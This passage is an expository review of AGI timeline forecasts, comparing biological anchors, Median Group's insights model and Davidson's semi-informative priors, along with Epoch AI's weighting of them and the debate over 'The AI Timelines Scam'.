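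AI Futures Project traces forecasts of this kind to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI in 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Moravec worked from the number of operations the brain performs each second. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution.

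Cotra's report is known as "biological anchors" because it bases its estimates on biology. One anchor is the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, and another is the computation evolution performed to produce that brain. Others use the size of the brain or the genome to estimate the size of the neural network. The estimates run from 10^24 to 10^52 operations. Cotra weighted them and projected when developers could afford each amount, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and a growing willingness to spend. Epoch AI lists the result as an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

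Like Median Group, Cotra combined an uncertain total with a rate of progress. Cotra's range spans 28 powers of ten but still produces fairly near dates because compute grows exponentially. If the compute that developers can afford rose tenfold every four years, crossing the entire range would take 112 years. In Median Group's model, insights arrive at a constant rate, so a tenfold increase in the number still to be found makes the wait ten times longer. Much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from this difference in growth, and equal uncertainty about both totals could still produce very different medians.

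Median Group also made a compute-based estimate, a rough model of deep reinforcement learning by Maltinsky and colleagues. It considers a scenario in which a simulated group of people works on building AGI. Median Group published the code and data so that readers could change the model's quantities or structure. The model's negative conclusion for the near term partly addresses the worry that the insights model leaves out AGI built from existing methods, but it covers only one way of building AGI from them.

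### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The forecast most like the insights model in form also came from Open Philanthropy. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort went into it and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036.

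The basic version treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failed years, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

1 / (γ + n/v)

Here 1/γ is the first-trial probability, the chance of success a forecaster would have given the first year of research. The number of "virtual successes", v, controls how fast repeated failure lowers the estimate, and a smaller v lowers it faster.

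In the standard case v is 1. The chance of failing in each of the next t years is then a product of fractions in which almost everything cancels, leaving:

P(AGI within t years) = 1 − (n + γ − 1) / (n + γ − 1 + t)

This is the Pareto forecast with α = 1, except that n + γ − 1 replaces T, the number of years research has already taken. Davidson notes the connection and extends it to other values of α, with v corresponding to α. He confirmed the match by simulation but did not prove it in general.

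The dates differ because of γ. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from its past record, amounts to setting γ = 2 and gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But someone applying it in 1956 would have estimated a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson finds that the Pareto distribution also makes early success too likely. At α = 1, one year of failure implies a 50% chance of success in the next year, just as 30 years of failure implies a 50% chance over the next 30. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in a year or two.

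Davidson therefore prefers a first-trial probability of about 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He bases this on comparisons of AGI with broader classes of projects, including 11 major scientific and technological efforts with a median completion time of 75 years, but calls all of these arguments "fairly weak". In the formula, a value of 1/300 has the same effect as adding 299 years of failure to the 64 real ones between 1956 and 2020.

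The table starts each forecast in 2020. Davidson published the 2036 figures for his own model and Laplace's rule, and the other figures follow from the formulas.

| Forecast | Chance in the next year | By 2036 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, from 1956 | 1.5% | 20% | 55% | 2085 |
| Pareto, α = 1, from 1945 | 1.3% | 18% | 52% | 2095 |
| Davidson, first-trial probability 1/300 | 0.27% | 4% | 18% | 2383 |
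| Pareto, α = 0.22, from 1945 | 0.29% | 4% | 15% | about 3700 |

The last two rows give nearly identical probabilities for the next few decades, but for different reasons. Davidson's probability is low because he thinks people should have expected AGI to be hard from the start. The Pareto distribution with α = 0.22, the value reconstructed from Epoch AI's figures, gives a low probability because it puts a lot of weight on enormous totals. Choosing one over the other moves the median by 1,300 years but hardly affects a plan for the 2030s.

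Davidson would probably reject an α of 0.22, since he argues for between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes and thinks values outside a small range have odd consequences. If the estimated yearly chance of success starts at 1/300, it halves after 300 years without success when there is 1 virtual success, and after only 66 years when there are 0.22.

He also measured effort in ways other than calendar time. In one version, each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years counts as a trial, and the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. Measuring effort by compute gives 15%. Both inputs were growing fast, so these versions count many more trials in the coming years than the past pace would suggest.

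The researcher-year version could also explain Median Group's straight line. If every 1% increase in total research effort yields the same number of insights, a field whose workforce grows exponentially will find insights at a constant rate, because its total effort grows by the same percentage each year. Unlike the insights model, Davidson's version also predicts that insights would come more slowly once the workforce stopped growing.

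For his final forecast, Davidson gave the calendar, researcher and compute versions 30% of the initial weight each and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting those weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020, he got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he considered plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

Davidson considers it a strength of his method that users don't have to judge what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come. The insights model requires that judgment unless the user chooses the Pareto distribution instead. Davidson's method does require a judgment of how hard AGI looked in 1956. That is hardly easier to make, but other research projects provide some evidence about it.

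The two models also treat past successes differently. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. If three are still missing after 64 years, Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being reached by 2036, and all three together a 0.8% chance. That figure is the same whether the field already has 997 other achievements or none. Davidson considers complete independence an aggressive assumption, and a field with 997 achievements has surely shown some ability to reach the next three. The insights model goes to the other extreme and assumes that the remaining insights will come exactly as fast as the earlier ones.

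### What reviewers made of it

The earliest assessments were favorable and short. An annual review of AI safety research, written to help donors choose between organisations, covered the 2018 model in a few sentences. The reviewer liked the method, considered it novel and was surprised that insights had arrived at a roughly constant rate. The 2019 edition called the revision an improvement but did not discuss the list of insights or the choice of distribution, so the praise applies more to the idea of the model than to the dates it forecast.

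Epoch AI's 2023 review compared the Insights model with four others. Epoch AI asked eight staff members how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate, then scaled each person's answers to add up to one and averaged them.

| Model | Chance by 2050 | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
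| Phase transitions | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insights model | 8% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |

The phase transitions model bases its forecast on how often the world economy has shifted to a much faster mode of growth. The whole brain emulation model estimates when computers will be able to simulate a human brain in detail.

Two of the eight gave the insights model no weight, and one person's 0.15 made up more than half of all the weight it received. Epoch AI's combined forecast was 27% by 2050, and leaving out the model, which had an overall weight of 0.03, would have changed that number by less than a percentage point.

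These weights reflect how much a small group of colleagues trusted each model relative to the others. None of the forecasts had come due, so the weights don't measure accuracy, and Epoch AI warns against reading them as exact probabilities. They also depend on which models are compared, so the insights model could have scored much higher against weaker models without anyone thinking better of it.

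Epoch AI doesn't explain the low weight in its review. In its comments on the weights, it describes the staff's preference for forecasts based on how the technology works and their reasons for distrusting the brain emulation model, but it doesn't discuss the insights model. The staff may have given the model a low weight because of the doubts about a constant rate that Epoch AI raises elsewhere in the review. Those who wanted an outside-view model may also have preferred Davidson's, which gives similar probabilities without a disputed list of discoveries. Either reason would explain the low weight without implying that Median Group's data were wrong.

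### The argument over "The AI Timelines Scam"

In a 2019 essay, Taylor asked who gains when people believe AGI is near. The essay's arguments about funding and secrecy drew plenty of disagreement, much of it about the word "scam". The donor reviewer agreed that secrecy can hide mediocre work but said a conscientious researcher with dangerous knowledge would be just as secretive. The reviewer had more sympathy for the argument about funders, but noted that every field tends to attract people who believe in it and thought "scam" seemed a harsh word for the result.

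An online commenter similarly complained that the essay used a word for fraud to describe honest people with unconscious biases. Taylor replied that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it knows they are lying. The commenter also thought Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias toward distant dates. This had some support at the time, since prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had said publicly that AGI was a long way off, and many in the field feared that a burst of hype would damage their credibility and funding.

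Taylor also wrote, as an important qualification, that the essay would have been substantially different, or wouldn't have existed, if the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon had seemed convincing. Incentives are a reason to check a forecast carefully, but they can't show that it is wrong. They also apply to an insights model whenever someone picks the share of insights already found.

Six years later, one participant in the discussion admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact. The participant wrote that AI's promoters in 2019, whatever their motives, had been right that others underrated it, even if "AGI" was the wrong name for what was coming.

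In a 2024 online discussion about having a baby, Taylor was still referring people to Median Group's 2018 insights model and its deep reinforcement learning estimate, with a warning that the second depends on a difficulty setting that is hard to estimate. Taylor also recommended another writer's article about diminishing returns in machine learning. A reader reasonably asked whether this meant that Taylor's timelines hadn't changed since 2018. The links suggest continued skepticism about AGI arriving soon, but they don't show Taylor's own estimate of the difficulty, because users of the calculator enter their own.

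### Forecasts in 2026

By contrast, forecasters who work from compute and current capabilities have mostly moved their estimates earlier. In 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2052 to 2040. Epoch AI attributes the change partly to a lower bar for what counts as transformative and partly to more confidence that scaling up deep learning would be enough. By 2026, the central estimates of prediction markets and compute-based models fell in the 2030s.

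AI Futures Project now bases its forecasts on measured AI performance rather than on estimates drawn from the brain. Its model estimates the compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The estimate draws on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines than before and somewhat more confidence in them, thanks to better modeling and evidence.

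Davidson's method gives a very different answer if it uses only the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. Adding five more years without AGI, through 2025, cuts his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. But he said the estimate should be adjusted using evidence about actual AI systems, and a great deal of that has appeared in the last few years.

Biological anchors now has a mixed reputation. Its focus on compute matched how the field later developed, but its original median now looks late to many forecasters. Later commentators concluded that one badly estimated parameter can ruin an entire forecast. An example is the growth rate of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were additional hardware. If AGI needs a million times more effective compute than developers have today, they will reach that level in 20 years if the supply doubles every year, but in six if it grows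 tenfold a year. Tenfold is roughly the rate that recent growth in training budgets and the usual estimates of algorithmic progress together imply.
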